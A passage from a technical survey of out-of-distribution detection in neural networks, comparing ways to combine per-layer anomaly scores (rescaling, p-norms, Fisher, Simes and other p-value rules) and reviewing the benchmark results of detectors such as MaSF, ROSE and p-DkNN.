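|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 97.6% | 94.9% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 81.4% | 55.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.0% | 96.5% |
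| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 89.4% | 87.9% |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, where the division raised detection by 26 to 35 points on the four outlier sets. The division made little difference on DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, perhaps because their layers already had deviations of similar size.

For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with CIFAR-100 outliers, the plain sum detected 42.2% of them and the rescaled sum detected 32.8%. Rescaling changes the layers' weights, and here the plain sum's accidental weights suited the outliers better. So the ablation supports rescaling as protection against a large failure but doesn't show that it always improves detection.

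*A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (2021) replaces the detector's Gram matrix with the largest activation in each feature map and gets marginally better results on average. This suggests that comparing values with minimum and maximum bounds matters more than the matrix. It also converts each layer's deviation to a p-value instead of dividing by the average. *A Multi-Scale Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermoscopic Images* (2023) keeps the division but first rescales the Gram values to between 0 and 1, so that all the bounds lie in the same interval.

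### Dividing by the mean or by the number of channels

Dividing each layer's score by its normal average gives every layer the same mean but not the same spread. In the three-layer example, the resulting standard deviations are 0.1, 0.125 and 0.25. The input that is unusual at the third layer has a total 5.1 standard deviations above normal, but the same six-standard-deviation anomaly at the first layer would give a total only 2.0 above normal. Standardising gives 3.5 in both cases.

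A simpler correction needs no calibration set. Hong and colleagues describe a chest X-ray detector that divides each layer's Mahalanobis score by the layer's number of channels (feature maps). The score grows with this number, so deep layers would otherwise have more influence on the combined score.

Dividing by the number of channels $d$ overcorrects for Gaussian features, because the score's standard deviation is only $\sqrt{2d}$ and the division shrinks it to $\sqrt{2/d}$. *FRODO* (Çallı, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), which also uses chest X-rays, takes scores from five ResNet layers with 64 to 2,048 channels. If those features were Gaussian, the last layer's score would vary 5.7 times as much as the first's in a plain sum, and dividing by $d$ would reverse that ratio. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ would make the spreads equal. Real features aren't Gaussian, though, and if a score's spread grows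 in proportion to its mean, dividing by $d$ is about right. It's safer to measure the spread on a calibration set than to guess which case applies.

### Multiplying a normal density for each layer

Another option is to fit a normal distribution to each layer's scores and multiply the densities. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) does this for generative models, which learn the distribution of their training data instead of assigning classes. The probability that such a model gives to an input can be a misleading anomaly score, because many of these models give *higher* probabilities to some outliers than to their own training data.

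Dauncey and colleagues measure how strongly an input would change the model if training continued on it. They take the gradient of the input's log-probability with respect to each layer's parameters and use the squared length of this gradient as the layer score. After training, the gradient should be small for familiar inputs and larger for unfamiliar ones. The gradient's size differs by orders of magnitude between layers, so a plain sum would depend on only a few of them.

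The logarithm of each score is close to normally distributed, so they fit a mean and standard deviation to it on held-out data. If $z_\ell$ is the standardised log score, then multiplying the densities and taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\log\prod_\ell p_\ell(x)=\tfrac12\sum_\ell z_\ell(x)^2+\text{constant}$$

The rule is therefore a sum of *squared* standardised scores. Squaring gives more weight to a large anomaly at one layer than to several small ones. It also flags inputs with unusually low scores. This may be undesirable for Mahalanobis scores, where a low value means the input is close to the centre of a class.

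On Glow, a normalizing flow with 1,353 layers, the method's average AUROC for single images was 85.2% across every pairing of five image datasets. A typicality test, which checks only how far an input's log-probability lies from the usual value, averaged about 72.6%, and combining p-values from the same layer scores gave 79.0%. The method still failed badly in some cases. When the model was trained on small ImageNet pictures and tested with photographs of celebrities' faces as outliers, the AUROC was 30%, well below the 50% expected by chance.

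### Sum, maximum or something in between

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, use gradients in a similar way but keep only the most unusual layer. Their layer score is

$$s_\ell(x)=g_\ell(x)^\top F_\ell^{-1}\,g_\ell(x)$$

where $g_\ell$ is the gradient for the layer's parameters and $F_\ell$ is the average of $g_\ell g_\ell^\top$ over the training data. The inverse matrix plays the same role as in the Mahalanobis distance. The full matrix is too large to compute, so they approximate it. (Dauncey and colleagues calculate that it would take about 7,700 terabytes to store for all the layers of their Glow model.)

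Choi and colleagues then standardise the scores, set negative values to zero, and combine them with a p-norm. They call the result ROSE:

$$\text{ROSE}(x)=\Big(\sum_\ell \max(z_\ell(x),0)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

Setting negative scores to zero prevents a layer where the input looks unusually normal from cancelling an anomaly in another layer. With $p=1$, the formula adds the positive scores. As $p$ grows, the largest score counts for more, and in the limit $p=\infty$ only the maximum remains, which is what Choi and colleagues use.

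The effect of this choice can be calculated for twelve layers whose standardised scores are independent and normally distributed. Each rule's threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, and the outliers raise either one layer's score by 4 or all twelve scores by 1.

| Aggregation rule | Detection rate, one layer raised by 4 | Detection rate, all layers raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 31% | 97% |
| 2-norm of the positive scores | 85% | 88% |
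| Maximum | 92% | 47% |

The sum is better at detecting a weak anomaly at many layers, and the maximum is better at detecting a strong anomaly at one. The 2-norm is never the best here, but it avoids the large failures of the other two, so it is attractive when the designer doesn't know which kind of anomaly to expect.

The published ROSE results don't compare different values of $p$, so they don't settle the question, but they do show that the complete method can work well. Choi and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder, a generative model that compresses and reconstructs images, on CIFAR-10. With SVHN outliers, ROSE had an AUROC of 90.7%, compared with 8.1% for the model's own probability. With LSUN scenes, which the researchers had resized themselves, ROSE's AUROC was only 52.6%, close to chance.

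### What rescaling leaves unsolved

Two scores can have the same mean and standard deviation but very different tails. An exponentially distributed score exceeds its mean by three standard deviations about 1.8% of the time, compared with 0.13% for a Gaussian score. If a detector takes the larger of these two scores and accepts 95% of normal inputs, the exponential score causes about three quarters of the false alarms. It also raises the threshold that anomalies at the other layer must exceed. Taking logarithms first, as Dauncey and colleagues do, can reduce the problem.

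Standardising also doesn't remove correlation between layers. In the three-layer example, the standardised total was 3.5 standard deviations above normal because the layers were independent. If every pair had a correlation of 0.9, the total would be only 2.1 above normal, even though the input would be *more* unusual because it breaks the layers' usual agreement. Dauncey and colleagues found strong correlations between neighbouring layers of their models, but these faded quickly with distance, which may be why multiplying the densities worked reasonably well. *CLASP* (2026), a detector for models that connect images and text, standardises its features and then estimates how they vary together.

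The mean and standard deviation used to standardise each layer's scores should come from normal inputs that the network wasn't trained on. The network may fit its training examples unusually closely, so their scores may be too low and too similar. Suppose a layer's scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 5 on training images, but 115 with a standard deviation of 10 on new in-distribution images. With the training figures, ordinary new images get an average standardised score of 3. If the detector sums the layer scores, a higher threshold can correct for the error in the mean, but the layer still gets twice the intended weight. If the detector takes the maximum, this layer will usually determine the result by itself.

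The Gram detector is an extreme case because its bounds contain every training image by construction. Its average deviation on the training set is zero, so the detector can't divide by it. Sastry and Oore use the average deviation on held-out images instead. Hong and colleagues' X-ray detector uses held-out data to estimate the class means and covariance as well. ROSE, however, takes its means and standard deviations from training samples.

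Standardising gives a layer that can't detect outliers as much influence as one that can. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) describes the purpose of a weighted combination as reducing the influence of ineffective layers. In-distribution means and standard deviations don't show which layers are ineffective, because standardising gives every layer a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the calibration set.

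When Çallı and colleagues tested their five layers on X-rays of the wrong body part or orientation, the middle layer worked best, with an AUROC of 99%, and performance fell in the layers before and after it. (The normal and abnormal X-rays came from different sources, which may have made the task easier.) Giving every layer an equal vote would dilute the middle layer's signal. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) allows unequal weights in its average over layers, but the designer has to choose them.

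## How are p-values from several layers combined?

P-values handle heavy tails by using the whole distribution of a layer's scores on in-distribution inputs, not only the mean and standard deviation. An input's p-value at a layer is the probability that an in-distribution input scores at least as high there, so a low p-value means the input is unusual.

A detector can estimate it by counting. With a calibration set $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the p-value at layer $\ell$ is

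$$p_\ell(x)=\frac{1+\#\{j:\ s_\ell(x_j)\ge s_\ell(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If the calibration set has 999 inputs and 19 of them score at least as high as the new one, the new input's p-value is 20/1000, or 0.02. A normal input is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so its p-value is 0.05 or lower 5% of the time. This holds for any score distribution, as long as the calibration inputs and the new input come from the same source and the network trained on neither. Statisticians call this a conformal p-value.

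Counting ranks loses some information. An input that scores just above every calibration input gets a p-value of 0.001 in this example, and so does one that scores a hundred times higher. This may partly explain why combining p-values did worse than multiplying normal densities in the tests by Dauncey and colleagues.

### Flagging an input when any layer is unusual

The simplest rule flags an input if its p-value is below 0.05 at any layer. Each layer alone accepts 95% of normal inputs, but an input has to pass at every layer. With ten independent layers, only $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of normal inputs pass. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the false alarm rate for $m$ independent layers and a cutoff of $\alpha$ as $1-(1-\alpha)^m$.

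If the ten layers always had identical p-values, the same rule would still accept 95%. Real layers fall between these two cases, so the cutoff alone doesn't determine the false alarm rate.

### The combination rules

Several rules combine $m$ p-values into one. In the table, $p_{(1)}\le\dots\le p_{(m)}$ are the p-values in increasing order. Case A has p-values of 0.01, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so one layer is very unusual and the others are ordinary. Case B has p-values of 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15, so every layer is slightly unusual.

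| Rule | Combined value | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | $P(\chi^2_{2m}\ge F)$, with $F=-2\sum_\ell\ln p_\ell$ | 0.054 | 0.024 |
| Simes | $\min_i\, m\,p_{(i)}/i$ | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Bonferroni | $m\,p_{(1)}$ | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Harmonic mean | $m\big/\sum_\ell (1/p_\ell)$ | 0.037 | 0.107 |
| Cauchy | $P(C\ge T)$, with $T=\frac1m\sum_\ell\tan\big((0.5-p_\ell)\pi\big)$ | 0.038 | 0.107 |
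| Twice the average | $\frac2m\sum_\ell p_\ell$ | 0.605 | 0.225 |

Fisher's rule combines the p-values from $m$ layers into the sum $F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_i$. For a normal input, each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so each term $-2\ln p_i$ follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. If the layers are independent, $F$ follows a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom, which gives the combined p-value. With four layers, the 5% cutoff for $F$ is 15.5. $F$ is 15.3 in case A and 17.7 in case B, so Fisher's rule flags only B.

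Bonferroni's rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of layers and ignores the rest. Simes's rule also multiplies the other p-values, using a smaller multiplier for each larger p-value, and takes the lowest result. In case B the four results are 0.32, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.15, so Simes's value is 0.15. Simes's value is never above Bonferroni's, so Simes's rule flags at least as many inputs at the same cutoff. At a 5% cutoff, Simes's rule flags case A but not case B, the opposite of Fisher's method.

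The harmonic mean and the Cauchy rule give almost the same results here because both transformations grow like $1/p$ when $p$ is small, so one tiny p-value can dominate the total. One tiny p-value has little effect on the rule that doubles the average p-value. If three of four layers have p-values of 0.5, that rule gives a combined p-value of 0.75 even when the fourth is zero.

*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) uses a simple Gaussian example to argue against adding raw scores. If an outlier raises one layer's score and lowers another's by the same amount, the sum doesn't change. With two independent layers, shifts of +3 and −3 standard deviations, and a 5% false alarm rate, the sum detects 5% of such outliers, while Bonferroni's rule detects at least 85%. Fisher's rule also handles this case, because the lowered score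 has a p-value close to 1, which adds almost nothing to $F$.

### What happens when the layers are dependent

Case B is strong evidence only if the four layers are independent. If they all measure nearly the same thing, four p-values of about 0.1 provide little more evidence than one.

Suppose all four layers are identical, so each gives the same p-value $p$. Then $F=-8\ln p$, which exceeds 15.5 whenever $p$ is below 0.144, so Fisher's nominal 5% test flags about 14% of normal inputs. With ten identical layers it flags 21%, and the rate approaches 37% as the number of layers grows.

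When every layer gives the same p-value, the other rules keep the false alarm rate at or below 5%. Simes, the harmonic mean and Cauchy return the shared p-value unchanged, so their rate stays at 5%. Bonferroni multiplies it by four and flags only 1.25% of normal inputs. Doubling the average p-value flags 2.5%.

Identical layers are an extreme case, though, and a rule that works for them could fail under a different kind of dependence. Bonferroni's rule never exceeds its nominal false alarm rate, whatever the dependence, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The harmonic mean can exceed its nominal rate even with two independent layers, where flagging every input with a harmonic mean below 0.05 gives about 5.5% false alarms.

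Some forms of dependence between layers make it necessary to double the average p-value. Suppose one layer has a uniform p-value $p_1$, and the other has $p_2=0.1-p_1$ when $p_1\le0.1$ and $p_2=p_1$ otherwise. Both are valid p-values, but their average is exactly 0.05 for 10% of normal inputs, so a 5% test on the average would give twice the intended false alarms. Vovk and Wang proved that doubling the average is enough for any dependence. However, the doubled average is very conservative when the layers are independent. With four independent layers, it flags about four normal inputs in a million at a nominal 5%, so it will also miss many outliers.

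Simes's rule is exact for independent layers. Benjamini and Yekutieli's correction makes it valid under any dependence between layers by dividing the cutoff by $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1m$, where $m$ is the number of layers. This divisor is about 2.1 for four layers and 3.0 for eleven.

### Recalibrating the combined value

A designer can also keep a rule whose assumptions fail and measure its false alarm rate directly. The detector computes the combined value, such as $F$, for every input in a held-out calibration set, then ranks the new input's value among them. With four identical layers, this moves the 5% cutoff for $F$ from 15.5 to 24.0, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05 at each layer. This method works for any combining rule and any dependence between layers. The calibration inputs should be different from the inputs used to compute the layers' p-values, which would otherwise be ranked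 against themselves.

Recalibration corrects the false alarm rate but not the double counting. Suppose three of the four layers are identical and the fourth is independent. After recalibration, the 5% cutoff for $F$ is 20.4. If the fourth layer has an ordinary p-value of 0.5, the detector flags the input once the p-value shared by the identical layers falls below 0.042. If the identical layers have a p-value of 0.5 instead, the fourth layer's must fall below 0.0003. A calibration set of 999 inputs can't produce a p-value that low, so the detector would miss an anomaly that appears only at the fourth layer.

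### Max-Simes-Fisher

In *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues use two of these rules in one detector, Max-Simes-Fisher or MaSF. It compares an image with training images of the class that the network predicts, in three stages:

1. In every channel, it takes the largest activation in the feature map and converts it to a p-value. Unusually low and unusually high values both count.
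2. In every layer, it combines the channels' p-values with Simes's rule.
3. It combines the layers' values with Fisher's rule and converts the total to a final p-value, using held-out images of the predicted class.

(The printed algorithm takes a maximum in the Simes step, but the definition elsewhere in the paper is a minimum.)

The second stage also corrects for the number of channels, since a layer with 512 channels will usually contain a small p-value by chance. The correction can be too strong when there are few images per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so no channel can have a p-value below 1/501. In a 512-channel layer, Bonferroni's rule would therefore always give a combined p-value of 1. Simes's rule can still reach 0.05, but only if at least 21 channels have the lowest possible p-value.

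Haroush and colleagues tried all eight combinations of maximum or mean in the feature maps and Fisher or Simes at each of the two later stages. They tested them on the 18 combinations of network, training set and outlier set from Lee and colleagues' benchmark, and reported the average detection rate at 95%.

| Across layers | Across channels | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | Simes | 96.4% | 91.1% |
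| Fisher | Fisher | 95.3% | 89.8% |
| Simes | Simes | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| Simes | Fisher | 90.1% | 80.1% |

Taking the maximum instead of the mean matters most, adding 5 to 10 points. Fisher's method does better than Simes's in every comparison when combining p-values across layers, which suggests that an anomaly usually affects many layers. Simes's method does better when combining them across channels, perhaps because only a few channels react or because the channels are strongly correlated.

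They also removed the Fisher stage and used a single layer near the end of the network. The best of the layers they tried detected 64.7% on average across the 18 cases, with a standard deviation of 21.5 points. The full detector averaged 96.4%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points. They didn't test earlier layers on their own in this comparison, so it shows that the end of the network isn't enough, but doesn't show whether Fisher's rule beats the best single layer.

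### How MaSF compares with other detectors

The main comparison includes the Gram matrix detector, the Mahalanobis detector and residual flow. The last two use layer weights fitted to adversarial images instead of real outliers. The TinyImageNet and LSUN outliers again come from the ODIN repository, with its faulty resizing, so the table lists the six cases with other outliers separately.

| Network, training set, outliers | Mahalanobis | Residual flow | Gram | MaSF |
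|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN | 89.6% | 86.1% | 96.1% | 98.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 62.2% | 48.9% | 89.3% | 83.7% |
| DenseNet, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 90.0% | 80.4% | 86.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN | 75.8% | 91.0% | 97.6% | 99.0% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100, SVHN | 41.9% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 89.7% |
| ResNet, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 94.1% | 96.6% | 85.8% | 98.0% |
| Average of these six | 76.9% | 81.1% | 88.3% | 92.6% |
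| Average of all 18 | 86.1% | 89.6% | 94.9% | 96.4% |

On the twelve cases with resized images, MaSF and the Gram detector score almost the same, at 98.3% and 98.2%. Nearly all of MaSF's advantage comes from the six cases in the table, where it averages four points more. Those six cases are better evidence than the overall average. The comparison may favor MaSF, because Haroush and colleagues picked the best of their eight combinations using the same outliers. The runners-up score 95.3%, slightly above the Gram detector's 94.9%.

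MaSF performs worse on DenseNet (95.2% on average) than on ResNet (97.7%). A DenseNet layer passes on its input alongside its output, so later layers contain copies of earlier features. Haroush and colleagues found that correlations between ResNet layers mostly fade with distance, while in DenseNet even distant layers remain correlated. This correlation makes Fisher's total vary more among normal inputs, so the detector needs a higher cutoff. Haroush and colleagues tried grouping layers with low correlation, applying Fisher within each group and Simes across the groups, but this improved the results only marginally.

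MaSF is also fast. On MobileNet-V2, a small network for phones, its statistics took 11.6 milliseconds per image in total, compared with 28.7 for Mahalanobis distances and 394 for Gram matrices. The network itself took 12.4 milliseconds. Using a random tenth of the channels lowered the average detection rate only from 96.4% to 95.2%.

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the aggregation rule. Haroush and colleagues kept the Mahalanobis score at each layer but replaced the learned weights with p-values and Fisher's rule. The average detection rate was 86.7%, compared with 83.9% for the original detector, even though the original also used the pixel change. However, the original averaged 86.1% in their main comparison, so most of this gain may come from a weaker run of the baseline. The effect also varied widely. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, Fisher's rule raised detection of LSUN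 scenes from 38% to 90% but lowered detection of SVHN from 67% to 23%.

### The two guarantees and their conditions

The stricter of MaSF's two results about false alarms applies when the detector computes a final p-value for every class and flags the input only if the largest is at most $\alpha$. The largest p-value is at least as high as the one for the input's true class, which is at most $\alpha$ with probability $\alpha$ or less. The false alarm rate is therefore at most $\alpha$. However, the detector can miss an outlier that resembles just one class.

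The other result covers the version used in the benchmark, which checks only the predicted class. A normal image that the network misclassifies may look very unusual for the wrong class. The false alarm rate is therefore bounded by

$$\alpha\,P(\text{correct prediction})+P(\text{wrong prediction})$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, this gives 9.75% for a network that is right 95% of the time and 28.75% for one that is right 75% of the time. These are worst cases, in which the detector flags every misclassified image.

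Both results require held-out images that are independent of the training set and of the new image. Within each class, the held-out images must also be independent draws from one distribution. The earlier stages can reuse training images because the final calibration corrects for any distortion this reuse introduces.

The benchmark runs don't meet these conditions. To match earlier work, Haroush and colleagues used training images at every stage, which voids the guarantee. They then set the cutoff on in-distribution test images so that it gave 5% false alarms. It is still reasonable to compare detectors by their detection rates, but these rates don't show that a nominal 5% test would give 5% false alarms in use.

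Haroush and colleagues tested this properly in a separate experiment with networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They used 800 held-out images per class for the final calibration and 200 to check the p-values, which were close to uniform, as expected from the theory. The average detection rate was 98.1%, the same as for these networks in the benchmark. They left out CIFAR-100 because its validation set is smaller, so the guarantee remains untested where calibrating each class is hardest.

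### How four other detectors deal with dependence

*A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) and *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) compute their p-values from nearest neighbours. Li and colleagues apply their method, MLOD, to several existing scores. Magesh and colleagues combine different kinds of score in one test.

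| Detector | Combination rule | Protection against dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | Fisher | Cutoff measured on normal inputs |
| Dziedzic and colleagues | Twice the average | Valid under any dependence |
| Li and colleagues | Fisher, Simes, Cauchy and variants | Varies by rule; none for Fisher |
| Magesh and colleagues | Simes with a stricter cutoff | Valid under any dependence |

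**Raghuram and colleagues.** At each layer, this detector finds the input's nearest neighbours in a set of normal examples and counts how many belong to each class. If $k_i$ of the $k$ neighbours belong to class $i$, and $\pi_i$ is the usual share of that class among neighbours of inputs with the same prediction, the layer score is

$$\sum_i k_i\log\frac{k_i}{k\,\pi_i}$$

The score is zero when the counts match the usual shares and grows as the counts move away from those shares. Raghuram and colleagues compute a p-value for each layer and for each pair of layers. A pair's p-value is the probability that a normal input scores at least as high as the input being tested at both layers. Ten layers give 45 pairs. The pairs can reveal a combination of scores that is rare even though neither score is extreme.

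These pair values aren't proper p-values. If two layers are independent, the joint probability is the product of two uniform numbers, which falls below 0.05 for about 20% of normal inputs. The pairs also overlap heavily. The detector corrects for both problems by setting its cutoff from the combined values of normal inputs. A cutoff from Fisher's chi-square distribution would give far too many false alarms. Haroush and colleagues correctly object that the final output isn't a valid p-value, but this matters little if the user only needs a decision at a measured false alarm rate.

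For adversarial images, the detector also combines p-values for every class other than the predicted one. An altered picture of a cat that the network classifies as a dog should look unusual for a dog but fairly normal for a cat. The score is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of the highest combined p-value among the other classes to the combined p-value for the predicted class.

In tests with ordinary outliers, including CIFAR-100 classes shown to a CIFAR-10 network, Raghuram and colleagues' detector beat two other nearest-neighbour methods that don't need outliers for training. It did worse than the Mahalanobis detector, which had trained on outliers from different classes of the same datasets. Replacing Fisher's rule with the harmonic mean gave similar or slightly worse results. The harmonic mean tolerates dependence between p-values better, but this helped little because the cutoff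 came from normal data under either rule.

Dziedzic and colleagues' p-DkNN reverses the usual starting assumption by rejecting an input unless there is enough evidence that it belongs to one class. At each layer, t-tests compare the input's distances to nearby examples of different classes. A small p-value is evidence for accepting the input, because it means the input is clearly closer to one class than to another.

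The detector averages each comparison's p-values over the layers and doubles the result, then averages over the competing classes and doubles again. To pass at a 5% level, the overall average must be at most about 0.0125. This is very strict. Dziedzic and colleagues report that a stringent version rejected 10% of normal MNIST digits, although the network classifies about 99% of them correctly. They relax the test by giving deeper layers more weight. For a weighted average with largest weight $w_{\max}$, the multiplier is the smaller of 2 and $1/w_{\max}$. Putting a weight of 0.8 on one layer therefore lowers the multiplier from 2 to 1.25, but makes the rule depend mostly on that layer.

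They compared p-DkNN with DkNN, an earlier detector based on neighbours' labels, and with a simple threshold on the network's confidence. All three accepted roughly 89 to 96% of normal inputs, with closely matched rates on each dataset. In eight tests with outliers from other datasets, p-DkNN accepted fewer outliers than DkNN in six and fewer than the confidence threshold in five, but it still accepted 16 to 41% of the outliers. It performed about as well as Raghuram and colleagues' detector on MNIST, better on SVHN and slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

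In an artificial test with three clusters of points, p-DkNN correctly rejected every point in a distant group, while Raghuram and colleagues' detector accepted 97.5% of them. A distant point can be clearly closest to one class, so p-DkNN also checks how far the point lies outside the region that the class's examples span. That check, not the p-values, accounted for all of those rejections.

**MLOD.** Li and colleagues compared five rules on the same p-values. One of them flags an input if the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for running many tests at once, rejects at any layer. This is exactly Simes's rule. With nearest-neighbour distances from a ResNet, the results were:

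| Rule | CIFAR-10, detection rate | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, detection rate | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 75.9% | 95.8% | 32.2% | 83.4% |
| Simes | 89.3% | 84.5% | 54.4% | 88.8% |
| Cauchy | 90.5% | 97.8% | 58.4% | 92.8% |
| Fisher | 92.5% | 96.9% | 65.2% | 93.3% |

Fisher's rule cut the share of missed outliers on CIFAR-10 from 24.1% to 7.5%, but Li and colleagues describe it with the chi-square cutoff, which assumes the layers are independent. If they used that cutoff here, the detector accepted fewer than 95% of normal inputs, which makes its detection rate look better than it should. AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, rose by only about one point on CIFAR-10. The ten-point gain on CIFAR-100 is more convincing.

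The Simes results have a clearer problem. Every flagged outlier scores higher than every accepted normal input, so the AUROC can't be lower than the detection rate times the acceptance rate. For the CIFAR-10 network, Simes's rule detected 79.3% of the Textures outliers. With 95% of normal inputs accepted, the AUROC should be at least 75%, but the paper lists 65.3%. Either the detector accepted far fewer normal inputs or the AUROC came from different scores. The comparison between Simes's rule and the others is therefore unreliable.

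Combining layers helped much less in MSDNet, a network with classifiers at several depths. With the energy score, which is computed from the classifiers' outputs, Fisher's rule raised the average detection rate on CIFAR-10 from 68.0% to 70.9%, but detection of SVHN fell from 65.9% to 60.0%. Perhaps each score adds less information to the others because all the classifiers are trained to predict the same labels.

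**Magesh and colleagues.** Their detector for ResNet combines eleven scores: Mahalanobis and Gram scores from five layers each, and the energy score. With the scores' p-values in increasing order, it flags an input if, for any $i$,

$$p_{(i)}\le\frac{\alpha\,i}{K\,(1+\varepsilon)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\right)}$$

where $K$ is the number of scores. This is Simes's rule with two corrections. The sum of fractions allows for any dependence between the scores, and the factor $1+\varepsilon$ allows for an unlucky calibration set.

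The second correction is needed because the 5% false alarm rate of ordinary conformal p-values is an average over all the calibration sets a designer might have drawn. With one score and 100 calibration inputs, the actual rate for a particular set has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points, so some designers will unknowingly deploy a detector with 9% false alarms. With 5,000 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points. Magesh and colleagues prove that, if the calibration set is large enough, their rule keeps the false alarm rate for the particular set in use below $\alpha$, with a probability the designer chooses in advance. A smaller $\varepsilon$ detects more outliers but needs more calibration data.

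The protection makes the test strict. With eleven scores, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, a single score can trigger a flag only if its p-value is at most 0.0015. With 5,000 calibration inputs, this means that at most six of them may score as high as the tested input. In the experiments, the networks were already trained, and the calibration images came from their training dataset. If the networks had learned from those images, the proof doesn't apply, which is also a problem in the MaSF benchmark. The measured false alarm rates still stayed below the bound.

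*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies a related problem. When a detector checks many inputs against one calibration set, the p-values of *different inputs* become dependent. This dependence alone can invalidate Fisher's test of whether a batch contains any outliers. The paper constructs more cautious p-values that are valid for the calibration set in use.

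Combining different kinds of score made Magesh and colleagues' results more even across outlier sets. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 10% (twice the rate used above), the combined scores detected between 97.0 and 98.0% of each of four outlier sets. Gram scores alone detected 92.3 to 96.0%, and the energy score 73.2 to 81.2%. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, report a similar benefit for generative models. They used Fisher's rule to combine a test based on an input's log-probability with one based on its gradient, and the combination was more accurate overall.

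The gain in Magesh and colleagues' experiments seems to come from the additional scores rather than the rule. They also tested the Gram scores alone, once with the usual rescaled sum and once with their own rule. The two detection rates differed by less than one percentage point in 15 of the 16 combinations of network, training set and outlier set. In the other, a DenseNet trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, their rule raised detection from 69.8% to 72.8%.

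## Can the whole list of layer scores be treated as a data point?

The layer pairs in Raghuram and colleagues' detector can reveal two scores that rarely occur together. A more general approach is to treat an input's whole list of layer scores as a data point and run a second anomaly detector on it. The designer fits this second detector only to the lists from in-distribution inputs, so fitting it requires no outliers.

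Suppose a network has two layers whose standardised scores have a correlation of 0.9, and a new input scores 1.2 at one layer and −1.2 at the other. Neither score is strange by itself, since about 23% of normal inputs lie at least that far from the mean at a given layer. The scores add up to 0, so a standardised sum makes the input look perfectly average. But normal inputs have similar scores at both layers. The difference between the two scores normally has a standard deviation of 0.45, and here it is 2.4. For scores $a$ and $b$ with correlation $\rho$, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the list from the mean list is

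$$\frac{a^2-2\rho ab+b^2}{1-\rho^2}=28.8$$

If the scores are Gaussian, 95% of normal inputs have a distance below 6.0. An input that scores 1.2 at both layers has a distance of only 1.5.

The Mahalanobis distance catches both this input and one with the two scores swapped, while a weighted sum with weights of 1 and −1 would catch only the first.

### What the second detector gives up

The second detector is less sensitive to any particular pattern because it tests for every possible one. The table shows this for twelve layers with normally distributed scores, when each rule accepts 95% of normal inputs.

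| Layers | What the outliers do | Detection rate, sum | Detection rate, Mahalanobis distance of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Raise one score by 4 | 31% | 76% |
| Independent | Raise every score by 1 | 97% | 60% |
| Correlation of 0.9 | Raise one score by 1.5 | 7% | 88% |
| Correlation of 0.9 | Raise every score by 1 | 28% | 8% |

The list detector is far better when an outlier breaks the usual agreement between layers, but far worse when all the scores rise together. Independent layers have no usual agreement, and for them the 2-norm of the positive scores, described in the section on rescaling, beats the list detector in both cases (85% and 88%).

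Like the sum of squared standardised scores, the Mahalanobis distance flags unusually low scores. In the two-layer example, an input that scores −3 at both layers has a distance of 9.5, above the cutoff of 6.0.

### One detector per class for text

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* applies this idea to text classifiers. For a network with $L$ layers and $C$ classes, Darrin and colleagues compute a matrix of $L\times C$ scores for each input. The entry for a layer and a class measures how far the input's activations at that layer lie from those of the training texts in that class. The detector then works in three steps:

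1. It takes the $L$ scores for one class as a list.
2. It compares this list with the lists of training texts from the same class, using an anomaly detector fitted to that class.
3. It does the same for every class and keeps the lowest result.

A normal input should look ordinary for at least one class, while an outlier should look unusual for all of them. (The cosine score compares an input with the whole training set, so it gives one list instead of one per class.)

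Darrin and colleagues tried five anomaly detectors in the second step. An isolation forest splits the training lists at random, one layer and one cutoff at a time, until each list is alone. Unusual lists tend to be alone after only a few splits. The local outlier factor compares the density of training lists around the new list with the density around its neighbours. The other three are the Mahalanobis, cosine and depth scores again, computed on lists of scores instead of activations. For comparison, they also tested simple statistics such as the mean and median, which need no training lists.

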